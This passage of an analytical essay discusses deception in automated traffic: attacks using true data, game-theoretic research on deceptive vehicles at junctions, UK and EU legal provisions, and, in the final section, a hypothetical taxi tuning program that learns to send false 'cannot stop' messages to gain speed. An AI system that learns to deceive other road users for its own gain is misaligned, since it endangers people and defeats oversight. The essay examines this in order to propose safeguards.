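An interaction attack does not need false messages. In the overtaking simulation, vehicle A could broadcast its exact position and speed ten times a second while it trapped vehicle B in the oncoming lane. Its signatures would be valid, and its messages would agree with B's cameras because A really is beside B. With complete data, Sedar and Kalalas' detector performed worst on messages that were correct but late, and A's messages would be correct and on time.

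Fossa and colleagues' technical advice, to reduce data divergence, makes sense against fake lidar points or altered signs, but it fits this attack badly because B's data were already accurate. Even if an engineer followed the advice and improved B's sensors, A would still trap B. Fossa and colleagues called B deceived and then recommended a fix for divergent data. Nobody appears to have acted on the recommendation, but it is a clearer example of wording leading to the wrong remedy than anything in Nikitas and colleagues' summary.

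B needs a better driving rule. It could give up overtaking sooner, slow down more, or vary the timing of its speed changes so that A could not anticipate them. A detector could also look for suspicious driving, such as a nearby car matching B's speed through three changes in a row. A flustered human driver might match B's speed by accident, but B should get out of the oncoming lane either way.

People can exploit true data too. Pedestrians can step out because automated cars always stop, for example. Fossa and colleagues report that Millard-Ball suggests rules to discourage these pedestrians from being over-assertive. Better sensors would only make the cars stop more reliably.

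### Making false messages less profitable

Researchers at the University of Huddersfield have tried to change what a vehicle gains by misleading others. *Decision-Making under Deception at Intersections* (2026) treats deception as a strategic choice as well as a security threat. It uses a Bayesian game, in which each player acts on probabilities because it is unsure about something, such as whether the other is honest.

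The players are a leading and a lagging vehicle at a junction. The model adds up penalties for lost efficiency, discomfort and danger, and adjusts them according to the probability of deception and the vehicles' relative positions. The researchers simulated a fixed rule for yielding, an adaptive one, and one based on a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which neither vehicle can gain by changing only its own. They report that equilibrium-based strategies greatly reduced the harm from deception and made the outcome fairer.

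A simpler penalty, with invented numbers, shows how this can change a vehicle's incentive. Suppose a false "cannot stop" message saves a vehicle 6 seconds, but the vehicle's score falls by 10 seconds multiplied by the probability that such a message is false. If half of these messages are false, the penalty is 5 seconds, and the vehicle still gains 1 second by sending one. If 70% are false, the penalty is 7 seconds, and the vehicle does better not to send one.

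A vehicle whose brakes really are failing would incur the same penalty, because the penalty depends on how likely the message is to be false, not on whether it is false. Designers would need some way to cancel the penalty in such cases, perhaps by checking the brakes afterwards. The penalty also has to be somewhere the cheat can't remove it. A fleet operator that wants its taxis to send true messages could build it into their software, but the woman with the parked car would delete it. For her, the road authority would need a penalty it controls, such as denying priority to a vehicle after its messages have proved false.

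A follow-up, *Strategic Coalition-Based Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles Under Deceptive Behaviour at Intersections* (2026), extends the approach to several vehicles, which it groups by direction. In a four-vehicle case, fixed rules became less efficient or more dangerous as deception increased. Deciding by group led to far fewer unsafe simultaneous movements than letting each vehicle decide separately.

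Both papers apply "deception" to self-interested vehicles that have not been hacked. The word does no harm there and may have helped, since a researcher who thinks of a false message as a strategy will naturally look for what makes it advantageous.

### British rules on what companies say

The United Kingdom's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* targets people and companies. Section 79 makes it an offence for a business to promote a product or service in a way likely to confuse road users about whether an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The prosecution does not have to prove that the business meant to confuse anyone. The business has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to prevent the confusion.

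Section 78 lets the government reserve certain words for authorised vehicles. The government had not chosen any words before 2026, so the offence was not in force, according to Morgan Lewis' *New restrictions on advertising self-driving vehicles in the UK* (2026). It laid regulations before Parliament on 7 July 2026, and Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* gives their effective date as 7 January 2027. Connected Automated Driving's *New regulation to protect terms used to describe self-driving vehicles* lists eight reserved terms, including "self-driving", "driverless" and "drive itself". "Robotaxi" and "AI driver" are not on the list, but a company that uses them confusingly can still commit the section 79 offence, and the same presumably applies to "Autopilot".

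Both offences carry up to two years in prison. A company's directors and managers can also be guilty if they consented to the offence or if it happened because of their neglect. A rule that covered only people who deceive would miss managers who were merely careless.

Under section 24, a company that runs automated vehicles, or is seeking permission to, commits an offence if it gives the minister false or misleading information relevant to the vehicles' safety, or fails to provide safety information that the law requires. Due diligence is again a defence. Destroying or altering such information is a separate offence which, unlike the first, requires an intention to keep accurate information from the minister. The maximum sentence is five years. According to the Act's list of contents, later sections create an aggravated offence for cases of death or serious injury and make senior managers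 liable.

Cruise's report to American regulators left out that its taxi had dragged a pedestrian, which is the kind of conduct that section 24 describes. But the section was not yet in force in August 2024, and the procedure for authorising vehicles was still not in force in 2025, according to a UK government consultation paper from that year.

None of these sections would apply to the woman at the junction, because she sells nothing and does not report to a minister. They could apply to the operator whose tuning program led its taxis to send false "cannot stop" messages. The operator could be guilty if it assured the minister that its safety messages were accurate without ever checking them, even if it believed what it said.

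### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (European Commission, 2025) summarise Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act as a ban on AI systems that deploy "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies if the objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour and this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

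In the article's wording, the AI system deploys the deceptive techniques. But the article prohibits placing such a system on the market, putting it into service or using it, and only people and organisations do those things. A regulator who enforces it will fine a company. Legislators can evidently describe a machine in mental terms and still put the duty on humans, as long as they state who has it.

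The word "purposefully" suggests that somebody must have intended the manipulation, but "or with the effect" suggests that the result may be enough. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban on manipulative techniques applies even if nobody intended to manipulate. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning. If intent is not required, the ban could cover a system that had learned to deceive by itself.

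The ban in Article 5 probably does not cover the driving systems of ordinary cars, though. Under Article 2(2) of the AI Act as adopted in 2024, only a few of the Act's provisions apply to high-risk AI systems in products covered by certain other EU laws, and Article 5 is not among those provisions. Those laws include the ones on vehicle type-approval, the official process a car model must pass before manufacturers can sell it. A driving system on which a car's safety depends would normally count as high-risk. A dashboard chatbot that talked a driver into repairs she didn't need might not, so the ban could apply to it.

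Even without that exception, the article would apply to few of the traffic cases. It concerns distorting a person's behaviour, and a roadside computer is not a person. The planner that speeds up at the kerb misleads a person, but she loses only a few seconds, which is hardly significant harm.

### False messages that nobody planned

Attributing all deception to humans also carries a risk. Fossa and colleagues accept that people can program machines to learn to deceive, but they do not consider a machine that learns to mislead without anyone intending it. Neither half of their advice covers that case.

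The taxis' false messages are an example. Nobody intended them to mislead in the first three months, so an investigator would find no human deceiver, and the other vehicles were not deceived in Fossa and colleagues' technical sense either. An engineer who applied both definitions strictly would have to call the messages a malfunction. He would replace the brake sensors, but the tuning program would bring the false messages back. Applying the definitions strictly would then have led to the kind of ineffective response that Fossa and colleagues expect from confusing them.

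They could answer that their practical advice is broader than their definition. Engineers can reduce divergences whatever caused them, and a plausibility check does not depend on anyone's intention. This is a good answer where a check can expose the falsehood. A false "cannot stop" message is harder to expose, because the crossing vehicle waits and only the taxi's brake records would show whether the taxi could have stopped.

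Regulators could require operators to check safety messages against such records and to prevent any program that rewards speed from changing the settings for those messages. Neither measure depends on finding someone who meant to deceive, and the second would stop the taxis' tuning program from spreading the false messages again.
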